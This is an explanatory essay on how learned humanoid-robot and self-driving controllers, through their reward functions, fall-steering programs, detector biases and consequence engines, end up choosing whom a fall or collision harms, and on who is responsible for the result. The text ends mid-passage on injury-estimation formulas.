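# How a Learned Robot Should Choose Between Physical Harms to Different People, and Who Is Responsible

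## What it means for a robot to choose between harms

Sometimes every movement open to a robot working among people puts somebody in danger, and the movement it makes determines who is at risk. Much of the detailed work on this problem concerns self-driving cars. Humanoid robots raise it too, because they are heavy, stand on two legs and sometimes fall over.

Suppose a humanoid robot about as heavy as a grown person trips while crossing a shopping centre, with an adult on its left and a child on its right. Its motors still work, so a quick step or a twist of the waist can influence which way it falls. It will probably hit the adult if it falls left, and may hit the child if it falls right. The company that built it never wrote a rule about adults and children.

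A robot chooses between harms, in the sense needed here, when its design makes one person's injury more likely than another's. It need not deliberate or even be able to detect people. If its recovery step happens to be weaker on one leg, so that it usually falls to the right, then whoever stands on the right bears more of the danger, and a different design would have moved that danger elsewhere. This is a broad use of the word. A steep staircase may injure children more often than adults, but it does not seem to make a choice, which is a good reason to look for the decision among the people who design such things. A robot differs mainly in that its movements depend on its surroundings, which gives its designers many more ways to change the outcome.

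### Harm, risk and dilemmas

Engineers in this field use "harm" to mean how badly a person would be injured if a given contact happened, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Risk is the probability of the contact multiplied by its harm. In the shopping centre example, with invented numbers, falling left hits the adult with probability 0.8 and harm 0.2, a risk of 0.16. Falling right hits the child with probability 0.4 and harm 0.6, a risk of 0.24. Falling left has the lower risk, even though it is twice as likely to hit someone. If the child stands a little further away and the probability of hitting them drops to 0.2, the risk of falling right drops to 0.12, but the child would still be hurt more than the adult if hit. People who want to minimise average risk would now have the robot fall right, while people who want to avoid the worst injury would still have it fall left.

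A dilemma is a situation in which every available action leaves someone exposed to serious harm. Whether the shopping centre case is a dilemma depends partly on what the robot can do. A robot that could fold straight down onto its own feet would not face one. The answer also depends on whether a harm of 0.2 counts as serious, which is a judgement that measurement can't settle.

### Where a trained controller keeps its priorities

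In a conventionally programmed robot, an engineer writes the rules of movement, so a rule such as "when falling, turn away from the shorter person" would be readable in the code. Many newer humanoids walk with a learned controller, called a policy. This is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into movements. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Engineers write a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each step of an attempt, and training adjusts the network to make the expected total score as high as it can. The engineers therefore decide what earns points without choosing the movements themselves.

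*ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full table of twenty weighted task rewards for a controller that lets the 64.5-kilogram humanoid Tiangong 3.0 walk, run and get up after a fall. The controller receives a reward of up to 1.2 for matching the commanded speed, for instance, and a penalty of 100 for keeping both feet planted too long at low speed. None of the terms is specifically about people. The closest is a penalty of 1 for each of the robot's body parts, other than the feet, that meets a force above 1 newton, roughly the weight of an apple. Above that threshold, the penalty doesn't depend on the force, so a brush against a person's sleeve and a blow to their head are penalized equally.

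The contact penalty also applies only while the robot is upright. It switches off when the torso drops below 0.9 metres or tilts by more than about 45 degrees, because a fallen robot has to push against the floor with its arms to get up. From that point the task score rewards raising the torso towards 1.261 metres and penalises rising too fast and straining or jerking the joints. A separate score, with equal weight, rewards resemblance to recorded human motion. The controller's inputs are the robot's rotation, the direction of gravity, its joint positions and speeds, its previous action and the commanded velocity. It has no camera input, so it can't distinguish between an adult, a child and an empty patch of floor. It recovered from pushes in 96.96% of trials. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a second getting-up controller with similar task rewards,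 including 2.5 for standing on the feet and 1 for increasing the force beneath them.

Knox and colleagues, following earlier work, write that leaving an outcome out of a reward function "implicitly expresses indifference" to that outcome. Such indifference can hurt people, because if kicking out to the right gets the torso up slightly sooner, training will favour the kick regardless of who is on the right. Something like this may already have happened. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes footage from China in which a Unitree G1 humanoid loses its balance at a show, thrashes its limbs as it hits the ground and bloodies the nose of a man, apparently its operator, who had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who says he works for the robotics firm Booster Robotics, blamed training that rewards standing up no matter what else happens. Chen was guessing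 at the G1's training from a video, but the reward table from Fu and colleagues, for a different robot, makes his guess plausible.

Designers can also include people in the reward, where the priority between them becomes a weight. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, describes reward functions with higher or lower collision penalties according to who or what the car hits. If the penalties for hitting the adult and the child are *w*ₐ and *w*_c, and the probabilities of each collision are *p*ₐ and *p*_c, training favours the action with the smallest *w*ₐ*p*ₐ + *w*_c*p*_c. If *w*_c is three times *w*ₐ, a well-trained controller will avoid a given probability of hitting the child by accepting up to three times that probability of hitting the adult. That ratio is a moral judgement, even though the designers may have chosen it because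 it made training run smoothly.

There is good evidence that weights can encode priorities nobody intended, though it comes from research on self-driving. Knox and colleagues used nine published reward functions to score a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Even the most cautious one scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds do. One of the nine came from a racing video game and can be judged less strictly, but it is hard to believe that the other teams intended this. All eight teams that described their process tuned the reward by trial and error until the driving looked right.

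Training data can lead a robot to favour some people over others even when it is programmed to weigh harm to them equally. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars on street images in which they had labelled 20,115 people as adults or children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children. At night, they missed 37.72% of adults and 63.20% of children. Suppose a controller gives adults and children the same collision penalty but can only count the people its detector finds. At the overall average rates, it would count 76% of adults and 56% of children, so a child would in effect weigh about three quarters as much as an adult.

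That calculation is crude and probably overstates the problem for a humanoid. Li and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from children's smaller size in the image, and a child two metres from a robot fills much more of the frame than one across a street. But size may not be the only cause. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) also suggests that street photographs contain few children, who are often in school when the pictures are taken, and that children run, play and bend down more than adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still lists the gap among the known biases of such detectors, citing an earlier study.

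Some robots have a safety filter, a separate module that checks each movement the controller proposes and alters any that would break a safety condition, such as keeping the arms at least 20 centimetres from any person. Such a filter is easier to inspect than a neural network, but it does not remove the choice between harms. If the robot is toppling between two people, there may be no movement that keeps the required distance from both, and the person whose condition the filter relaxes first gets less protection.

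### Three meanings of responsibility

Arguments about such accidents often confuse three things that people call responsibility. Responsibility for the danger is the degree to which an endangered person's own conduct created the risk. If the adult in the shopping centre had shoved the robot as a joke, the adult would bear much of this responsibility and the child none. The avoidance duty is the share of the effort to prevent a collision that falls to the robot or to a person. An adult who sees the robot sway can step back, but a small child may not know to. Accountability is the obligation to explain the injury, pay for it or take the blame afterwards. Those who might be accountable include the manufacturer, whoever trained the controller and the shopping centre that let the robot in. Some philosophers think there may be no human who can fairly be blamed for harm caused by a learning machine,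 a claim known as the responsibility gap.

Who created the danger, what the robot should do, and who is responsible for the outcome are separate questions. If an adult shoves a robot and it starts to fall, the adult created the danger, but the robot should still avoid landing on that adult if it can, and the manufacturer may still have to explain why one shove was enough to knock it over.

Public reactions to a real case show how easily people confuse these terms. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that in 2026 a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. He was not seriously hurt. One commenter asked who answers for harm done by an autonomous robot, which is a question about accountability. Another called it the "kids' fault for standing there", since everyone else had moved. This seems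 to hold the boy responsible for the danger, though he had done nothing to set off the kick. At most he failed in an avoidance duty, and it is doubtful that a young child at a show has much of one. His mother complained that the staff were slow to react, which concerns the venue's accountability. Written standards would normally help settle what the venue is accountable for, but in June 2026 the safety requirements for self-balancing robots from ISO, the international standards body, were still a committee draft, and they cover industrial sites only.

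### The trolley problem

The standard philosophical case for conflicts of this kind comes from the English philosopher Philippa Foot. In 1967 she imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person's death would save five, but steering the tram towards the one man seems right and framing the innocent man does not. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle the trolley problem. In one of the two best-known variants, a bystander can divert the trolley with a switch. In the other, the bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people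 approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, though each saves four lives on balance.

The variants separate considerations that matter for robots. One is numbers: other things equal, it seems better that fewer people get hurt.

Another distinction is between doing harm and allowing it. The bystander who leaves the switch alone allows five deaths, whereas Foot's tram driver kills somebody on either track. A falling humanoid is much more like the driver, because its own body is the danger whichever way it falls. Even if the robot goes limp, it seems hard to say that it merely allows harm, since somebody designed that response too. The distinction matters more when the robot is standing safely and could step in to shield a child from a falling shelf.

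Harming someone as a means also differs from harming someone as a side effect. A robot that grabs the adult to stay on its feet uses the adult's body as a support, much as the bystander on the bridge uses the heavy man. A robot that steers away from the child and lands on the adult harms the adult as a side effect. Many people judge harm as a means more harshly. The reward from Fu and colleagues has no term that separates the two.

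In another variant, the man on the bridge is the villain who tied the five people to the track, and a majority are then willing to push him. Responsibility for the danger seems to change what people think may be done to someone, though how much it should is a separate question. The trolley cases are also limited because they stipulate exactly who will die. A robot has only estimates, and the cases don't help compare a likely bruise with an unlikely fracture.

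### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor's 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* provides the usual vocabulary for the different ways a robot could handle such distinctions. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cockpit alarm that warns of an approaching plane, has ethical considerations built into its design. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation at hand and can resolve conflicts between them. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

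Toward bystanders, the getting-up controller from Fu and colleagues is only an ethical impact agent. With a camera and a heavier penalty for hitting children, it would become an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent would have to work out how each fall would affect the adult and the child, then apply a stated principle to the result. Moor thought that aiming only for implicit agents was too modest. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) adds that because explicit agents are still not full moral agents, their developers or deployers must make sure that the reasoning is ethical. Explicit reasoning makes the robot's priority easier to check, but it doesn't relieve anyone of accountability.

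Moor counts the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories as explicit agents. Asimov's First Law, from 1942, forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires it to obey humans and the Third to protect itself, each only where this does not conflict with the laws above it. Moor objects that the First Law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or to interfere with any human plan that carried some risk. The shopping centre case shows a different fault, which is that the laws do not rank harm to one human against harm to another. The robot injures the adult if it falls left, the child if it falls right, and one of them anyway if it does nothing.

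Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work on machine ethics, tried to build an agent that can weigh conflicting duties. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. The robot weighs the good the medicine would do, the harm of missing it and the patient's right to refuse. A learning algorithm used cases that humans had already judged to derive the principle that the robot should challenge a refusal when accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would badly damage the patient's welfare. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the size and timing of the possible harm in advance.

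A toppling robot has about a second to act and no figures from a doctor to work from. The Andersons also hold that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. This rule is reasonable for medicine reminders, where the robot can stop and call someone. A robot that is already falling cannot leave the decision to a person, so the rule would have to apply earlier, when somebody decides whether to let it walk through the shopping centre.

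## Where a falling humanoid lands

A falling humanoid can still influence where it lands. Engineers first showed this with a conventional program, in which people can inspect every step of the choice. Most of the fall controllers that research groups have published since late 2025 are neural networks trained in simulation to protect the robot.

### Steering a fall

In *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots* (2014), Goswami, Yun and colleagues described what they believed was the first working controller that tries to change the direction of a humanoid's fall. They wanted to keep a falling robot from hitting people or fragile objects. Goswami worked at Honda's research institute in California.

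A fall predictor runs continuously alongside the ordinary balance controller. It tracks quantities such as the robot's lean, its joint angles and the forces under its feet, and compares them with a boundary beyond which the balance controller can no longer recover. Once the robot crosses that boundary, the program stops trying to keep it upright and uses the remaining time to influence where it lands.

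There isn't much of it. A full-sized humanoid that gets a mild push while standing still takes about 800 to 900 milliseconds to reach the ground, and many falls are quicker. Detailed planning would take too long, so the program treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, with all its mass at one point and a pivot at the foot. If the robot topples over an edge of its foot, conservation of energy gives the speed at which it rotates when it has reached a lean angle φ:

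φ̇ = √(2(*E* − *mgL* cos φ) / *I*)

Here *E* is the total energy, *m* the robot's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *L* the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass, and *I* the moment of inertia about the pivot. The program uses this model to estimate how long it can usefully act and which way the robot is falling.

The program also needs a map of the surroundings. It draws an upright cylinder around the robot and around everything within 1.5 times the robot's height, so each looks like a circle from above. It then widens every other circle by the robot's own radius and shrinks the robot to a point, a standard technique in motion planning. The robot can fall without hitting anything along any straight line from that point that misses the widened circles. These open directions form wedges called free cones. As an invented example, suppose the robot's circle has a radius of 30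 centimetres and an adult with a radius of 25 centimetres stands a metre away. The adult's widened circle has a radius of 55 centimetres and blocks an arc of about 67 degrees.

Each possible fall direction gets two scores. The first, *s*₁, measures how safe the direction is relative to the others, and the second, *s*₂, measures how close it is to the middle of a free cone. The total is *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂, where the weights add up to 1. Goswami and colleagues set both weights to one half in their simulations. A lower total is better, and the middle of the widest cone scores zero.

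The robot can't freely choose the direction that scores best, because as it topples it pivots about an edge of the area its feet cover, much as a chair tips over its front legs. The program first tries to redirect the fall by moving that edge. It compares doing nothing, lifting a leg and taking a step. To choose a step, it divides the floor within reach into small cells, 5 centimetres wide for a full-sized robot, and works out which way the robot would fall after planting its foot in each one. If none of these options is good enough, the program adds inertia shaping, which means swinging the arms and bending the torso to redistribute the robot's mass and slightly change the direction of the fall. Past a certain lean angle, the program switches off all the motors to protect them from the impact.

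Goswami and colleagues simulated pushing a robot, 1.3 metres tall and weighing 54 kilograms, towards an object 1.2 metres in front of it. Without fall control, its head would have hit the object. Stepping turned the fall about 100 degrees away. Stepping followed by inertia shaping turned it about 180 degrees, so that the robot bent over backwards and landed almost directly behind where it had stood. In another simulation, with four objects around the robot, lifting a leg was enough for a forward push of 210 newtons, but at 235 newtons the robot needed both a step and an arm swing.

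The physical trials used NAO, a robot 57 centimetres tall and weighing 5.2 kilograms. The team divided the half-circle in front of it into four 45-degree sectors and stood dolls in three of them. A mechanical arm pushed the robot from behind. The team moved the empty sector between trials, and the robot fell into it in all four trials.

This is good evidence that a small robot can steer a fall, but weaker evidence that a large one could do so among people. The dolls stood still and the program had their positions in advance. In another NAO trial, the program predicted a fall 114 degrees from straight ahead, but the robot fell at about 90 because its pivot had shifted from a corner of the foot to an edge. An error of 24 degrees puts the robot about 40 centimetres off target at one metre, roughly the width of an adult's shoulders. A robot that aims for a narrow gap with that accuracy could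 hit somebody who would have been safe if it had done nothing. The NAO's motors also stalled under load, so the same push did not always lead to the same fall. Goswami and colleagues expected a full-sized robot to do better because it takes longer to fall, but they tested full-sized robots only in simulation.

### When no direction is safe

Sometimes none of the available movements would make the robot fall into a gap. The program then chooses the movement with the lowest score, which is the one that brings the robot closest to a gap, and swings the arms to push the fall further that way. This is sensible if a glancing blow is better than a direct hit, but it also determines who receives the glancing blow.

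The program uses only geometry to choose where the robot falls. It records each cylinder's position and width, so it can't distinguish a person from a potted plant of the same width. Suppose the robot can only fall 10 degrees inside the arc that an adult blocks or 5 degrees inside the arc that a child blocks. If the program chooses the direction closest to a gap, the robot will fall on the child, even if the adult is replaced with a cardboard cut-out.

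Because a child is narrower than an adult, the program keeps less space clear around the child, who is probably easier to injure. A child with a radius of 15 centimetres, a metre away, blocks an arc of about 53 degrees, compared with the adult's 67. The smaller arc is geometrically correct because a narrow target is easier to miss. A designer could still deliberately widen a child's circle, or multiply the score of any direction that leads to a person, though choosing the multiplier would require an estimate of how badly each fall would hurt.

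Surrounding crowds and moving people are harder problems to fix. The scores depend on there being a gap somewhere, so it is unclear which plan the program would choose if a crowd stood all the way round the robot. The program also chooses its plan once, at the start, and assumes that nothing around the robot moves, but somebody walking at a normal pace covers about a metre in the time the robot takes to fall. Goswami and colleagues mention moving people as a future extension.

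The scoring rule has these faults, but an engineer can read it, notice that it counts everything alike, and change it. Doing the same with later controllers is much harder.

### Controllers that learn to fall

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a fall controller for the Unitree G1. They disrupted a simulated G1 as it walked, using pushes, slips, trips, delays, faulty sensor readings and errors in the model of its body, and recorded 81,920 sequences that ended in a fall. They then trained a small neural network on these sequences to predict falls. Their preferred version misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls and gave about 0.41 seconds of warning before impact.

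A second network then takes over the body. Its inputs are the tilt and rotation of the pelvis, the direction of gravity, the positions and speeds of the joints, and its own previous commands, with no information about the room.

Its reward function penalises contact forces, excessive loads on the joints, torques beyond the motors' ratings and violent movements. The contact penalty multiplies the force on each part of the robot by a weight based on what the part costs to replace and how much the robot needs it. Parts such as the head and hands have a weight of 1,000, the shins and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5, so a newton on the hand is penalised as much as 2,000 newtons on the elbow. As a result, the network learned to turn sideways falls so that the rigid torso lands first, brace with its elbows and flip its hands up out of the way. It sometimes twists its waist through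 180 degrees, which no human could do.

Across more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 newtons, 68.3% less than the average of 4,036 newtons when the ordinary walking controller kept running until the robot hit the ground. The walking controller is a weak baseline, however. Engineers commonly put a falling robot into damping mode, in which the joints give way slowly against resistance, and the reduction compared with damping is about 59%. On a real G1, Meng and colleagues found that peak impulse (force added up over a short time) was 22.1% lower than with damping. This agrees with the simulation, where a similar measure fell by 18%. The 68.3% figure therefore depends a good deal on the choice of measure and baseline.

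No term in the reward concerns people. Bystanders get some incidental benefit from softer landings, because whatever the robot lands on receives the same force as the robot does. But the weights reduce this benefit by barely penalizing blows through the elbow, and a hard elbow with a falling robot behind it can injure someone.

### How leaving people out sets a priority

It helps to write down what training minimises in a slightly longer form than the engineers use:

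total cost = weighted forces on the robot + λ × harm to bystanders

A reward that has no term for bystanders sets λ to zero, the implicit indifference that Knox and colleagues describe. The SafeFall weights rank the robot's head and hands first, then its shins and shoulders, then its torso, and don't include people.

It would be unfair to attribute this view to Meng and colleagues, who wanted to stop expensive robots from breaking and hoped this would let other researchers try more daring experiments. Setting λ to zero does no harm on a clear laboratory floor, but it starts to matter when somebody takes the robot to a shopping centre without changing the controller.

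The omission also affects the robot's behavior less directly than the formula may suggest, because the simulation contained no people and training never involved harming one to protect the robot's hands. The trained robot falls the same way whether the floor beside it is empty or a child is sitting there. When there are two bystanders, the formula gives zero weight to harming either one, so which one the robot hits depends on a habit such as rolling left to spare its wrists.

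Other fall controllers from the same period have the same gap. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) note that a falling humanoid can damage surrounding objects as well as itself, but none of the nine terms in their reward is about the surroundings. Their G1 learned to brace itself with its arms bent into a triangle and to spread its legs, which lowers its body and reduces sliding. Spread legs also cover more floor, and in the scheme from Goswami and colleagues, a wider robot would shrink every free cone around it. Shi and colleagues hope to add perception of nearby objects later.

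Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, started from five recordings of people falling and getting up. Eleven of their fourteen reward terms are for matching the human poses and moving smoothly within the robot's limits, and the other three are for reducing the shock to its body. They list the lack of vision and touch as a limitation.

Vision alone does not teach a falling robot to avoid bystanders. Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, gave a G1 a depth camera on its head so it could account for stairs and slopes as it fell. In simulated falls, the robot got up and stayed up 90.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a version without the camera. Of the reward's twenty terms, the most relevant to bystanders is a penalty of 0.1 for undesired contacts, which doesn't distinguish a person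 from a step. The simulated training scenes consisted only of flat, wavy and rough ground, slopes and stairs.

A person standing close by would appear to this controller as an unfamiliar shape in a depth image, and it has been trained to use nearby shapes as supports. It might well put an arm out against a person as it does against a stair, though this is a guess, since the physical tests used stairs, stones, boxes and platforms. Adding cameras is also a more general worry when the reward leaves people out. Most of these rewards penalise the force on the robot, and people are softer than floors, so a controller that could recognise soft things and still had λ at zero would earn a better score by landing on someone. That would be harm as a means, and it could emerge without any code about people.

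Padding protects whoever the robot hits, without the robot having to identify them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered parts of a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag, the padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 megapascals to 8.0. Their learned fall controller is rewarded when chosen parts, such as the forearms, touch the ground, and its reward too has no term for people. Enough padding could make the blow mild enough to turn some dilemmas into ordinary accidents, but it is unclear how many, because a punching bag is a poor model of a face.

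### The danger after landing

The man in China whose nose was bloodied by a G1 had reached in to catch the thrashing robot, so better aim would not have prevented his injury. The program from Goswami and colleagues would have switched the motors off before the robot hit the ground. They included that step to protect the motors, but it might also have prevented the injury.

Newer controllers from Xu and colleagues and from Azulay and colleagues instead combine falling and getting up in one network, because the way a robot lands affects how easily it can rise. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the robot was back on its feet in about two and a half seconds on average. Somebody who rushed in to help would reach the robot when its arms and knees were already pushing against the floor. The simplest remedy is to keep the robot limp until nobody is within reach, which delays it by a few seconds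 and doesn't require deciding whose safety comes first.

### Whether such dilemmas are worth designing for

Humanoids differ from self-driving cars in a way that matters for how engineers should treat dilemmas. Some writers on self-driving cars think dilemmas deserve little attention from engineers, and their arguments are still worth considering.

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that the standard cases are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. A car would rarely face one, would have trouble recognising it, and would seldom have enough control left to act on a preference between victims. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the standard case assumes both that a crash is unavoidable and that the car can still choose what to hit. These are rarely both true, because a car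 with that much control could usually brake. He would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view of the pavement.

For a falling humanoid, both assumptions can easily hold at once. Once the robot has crossed the fall predictor's boundary, it cannot avoid hitting the ground, but it can still change the direction of its fall by 90 degrees or more. The NAO trials demonstrated this physically, on a small scale.

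A humanoid also can't rely on braking the way a car can, because a stopped car is stable, whereas a humanoid has to balance even to stand still. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a controller to bring a G1 to a standstill on command, along with two networks that estimate whether stopping is still possible. In simulation, the robot stopped safely from 96.4% of 179,650 starting poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and declined at higher speeds. When they triggered the stop near the worst moment of the most difficult movements, it failed in 45 of 50 trials. If the networks estimate that a stop would fail, the system switches to a fall mode, which in this version is only damping. Pressing the emergency stop on a running humanoid can therefore start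 a fall, and neither network accounts for who is standing nearby.

A controller that runs 50 times a second, as SafeFall does, can issue about 20 commands in 0.41 seconds, though no person could deliberate that quickly. The motors are a tighter limit than the controller's speed. Recognising the situation is more of a problem. Predicting the fall seems manageable, but Azulay and colleagues point out that fast rotation and the robot's own limbs disrupt the camera's view on the way down. A robot would probably need to keep track of the people around it before it trips.

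It is difficult to say how rare such falls are. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) lists 126 recorded events in work between people and humanoids, and the most common of its twelve types is a fall onto a person, with 18 events. That is reason to take the accident seriously, but the count doesn't measure how often humanoids fall per hour of use, or in how many of the 18 events the robot had anywhere better to land. The number of such falls per year also depends on how many robots are in use. To take invented numbers, if 10,000 robots each fell once a month and one fall in 1,000 left no reachable gap between people, there would be 120 such falls a year. The true numbers could be far lower.

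Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raise a different objection in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They accept that cars will crash and that somebody must decide in advance how, but they doubt that the trolley problem is a good model for that decision. In the trolley problem, one person chooses on the spot, knows exactly what will happen, and can set aside questions of legal and moral responsibility. A car's designers decide as a group, beforehand and under uncertainty, and may have to answer for the result. All of this applies to humanoids, and it favours designing for falls while counting only against copying the answer from a thought experiment.

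Geoff Keeling, also a philosopher, defends the thought experiments in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argues that an unlikely case can still be useful because it isolates one morally relevant factor, and what we learn about that factor can inform decisions about everyday risks. This seems right, but it doesn't show that engineers should spend much time on the extreme cases themselves, and here Himmelreich's preference for ordinary situations is persuasive. The most common falls near people probably involve one bystander and plenty of empty floor. We don't need a moral theory to see that the robot should fall on the floor, but none of the learned controllers above is trained to do so.

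The ordinary problem and the dilemma are difficult to separate in practice. Goswami and colleagues had the uncontroversial goal of finding gaps, but to do this they had to score every direction, and a program that does so also picks one when all of them are bad. An engineer who adds a penalty for hitting bystanders to a learned controller's reward will face the same problem, because the penalty must have a size and must either be the same for everyone or vary between people. Even if designers choose not to think about dilemmas, a robot built to avoid people will still do something when it can't avoid everyone.

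## Predicting what each action would do to each person

To choose between two bad options, a robot must predict how each would affect everyone nearby. The fall program from Goswami and colleagues predicts where the robot will land, but not how badly the fall would hurt anyone. In the same year, another team built a robot that scored the outcome for a human, using a second small robot in place of the human.

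### Simulating the options

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside the ordinary controller. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates what would happen to the robot and to anyone else moving nearby. Each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a short rule uses the scores to limit what the controller may do.

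They illustrate this with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human, and neither falls in |
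| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls into the hole |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the human least unsafe. Here it goes ahead right and deliberately bumps into the human, because a score of 4 is better than 10.

This gives the human absolute priority over the robot. If driving into the hole were the only way to lower the human's score from 1 to 0, the robot would have to do it. The scores also combine an outcome's likelihood with its severity, since a probable fall into the hole already counts as 10.

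For the physical trials, the team used e-pucks, robots about the size of a hockey puck. One had the consequence engine. Another stood in for the human and drove straight at a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that it couldn't sense. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in the half second between updates it could simulate about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Each action was a destination on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. With so many actions, the team replaced the hand-picked scores with a formula that favoured destinations near the goal and, when another robot was in danger, destinations near that robot.

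With one proxy human, which was also a robot, the robot succeeded in every run. It left its route and cut across the proxy's path, triggering the proxy's collision avoidance, which turned the proxy away from the hole. The engine assumed the proxy would keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed. This was slightly wrong, but the engine restarted from updated positions every half second, so the error shrank as the two robots got closer.

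An external tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the team had programmed the hole into the simulation, which made prediction easier. A falling humanoid would also benefit much less from frequent updates. SafeFall's predictor gives about 0.41 seconds of warning, less than one cycle of this engine, so the robot would have to get its forecast right the first time. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) later proposed another method for ethical robots that relies on internal simulation rather than on verifying logical statements.

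### Two people in danger at once

Winfield and colleagues then added a second proxy human, the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The robot rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

In the failed runs, the robot clearly had time to rescue one of the two proxy humans. Videos showed that it sometimes started towards one, detected the other almost immediately and changed direction. This dithering, as Winfield calls it, took up so much time that the robot reached neither.

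The rule can't choose between two humans because its designers wrote it for one. If the robot heads for either human, the other falls into the hole, so each option leaves one human safe and one with a score of 10. The engine also doesn't store its last choice. It compares the two options again every half second, and a difference of a few millimetres can reverse the answer. The successful runs were partly luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or time. The engine therefore sometimes registered one danger first, and the robot was well on its way before the other appeared.

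A reader's comment on the blog post quotes a solution from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot that faces an exact tie picks at random and then sticks to its choice. Sticking to the choice matters because a robot that tossed a coin at every update would change target about once a second on average, and would dither as badly as before. Committing to one choice would probably have turned most of the 14 failures into single rescues, although Winfield and colleagues did not test this. It need not have prevented the double rescues, because the robot could choose again once the first proxy human was safe.

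When circumstances change, a committed robot might keep driving towards somebody who has already stopped, while the other person walks into the hole. One compromise is to switch only when the new target's score is better by some margin, which a designer would have to choose.

Random choice affects who gets rescued, not whether anyone does, and it gives both people the same chance. Committing to whoever the robot notices first is just as impartial when the choice is between two identical e-pucks. But it may favor an adult over a child, since the pedestrian detectors for cars that Li and colleagues tested missed children almost twice as often as adults.

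Winfield and colleagues left out a tie-break because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person, but a weaker reason to let the robot dither, because almost any tie-break would have saved more of the proxy humans than having none.

### Estimating an injury

A score of 4 for a gentle collision is a guess. Self-driving car researchers can make better estimates because they have decades of crash records, though only parts of their models apply to robots.

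Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes grade 1 as minor and grade 5 as life-threatening. A person's maximum AIS (MAIS) is the grade of their worst injury. MAIS3+ means that this injury is grade 3 (serious) or higher.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the probability of a MAIS3+ injury as their harm score. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car. A neural network predicts where each other road user will go, as a most likely position with a spread of probability around it, and the planner calculates the chance that the car will hit them. It then estimates how much a collision would change the velocity of person A when vehicle B hits them:

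Δ*v*ₐ = *m*_B / (*m*ₐ + *m*_B) × √(*v*ₐ² + *v*_B² − 2*v*ₐ*v*_B cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction divides the change between them according to mass, with the larger share going to whichever is lighter. A second formula, a logistic curve, converts the change in velocity into harm:

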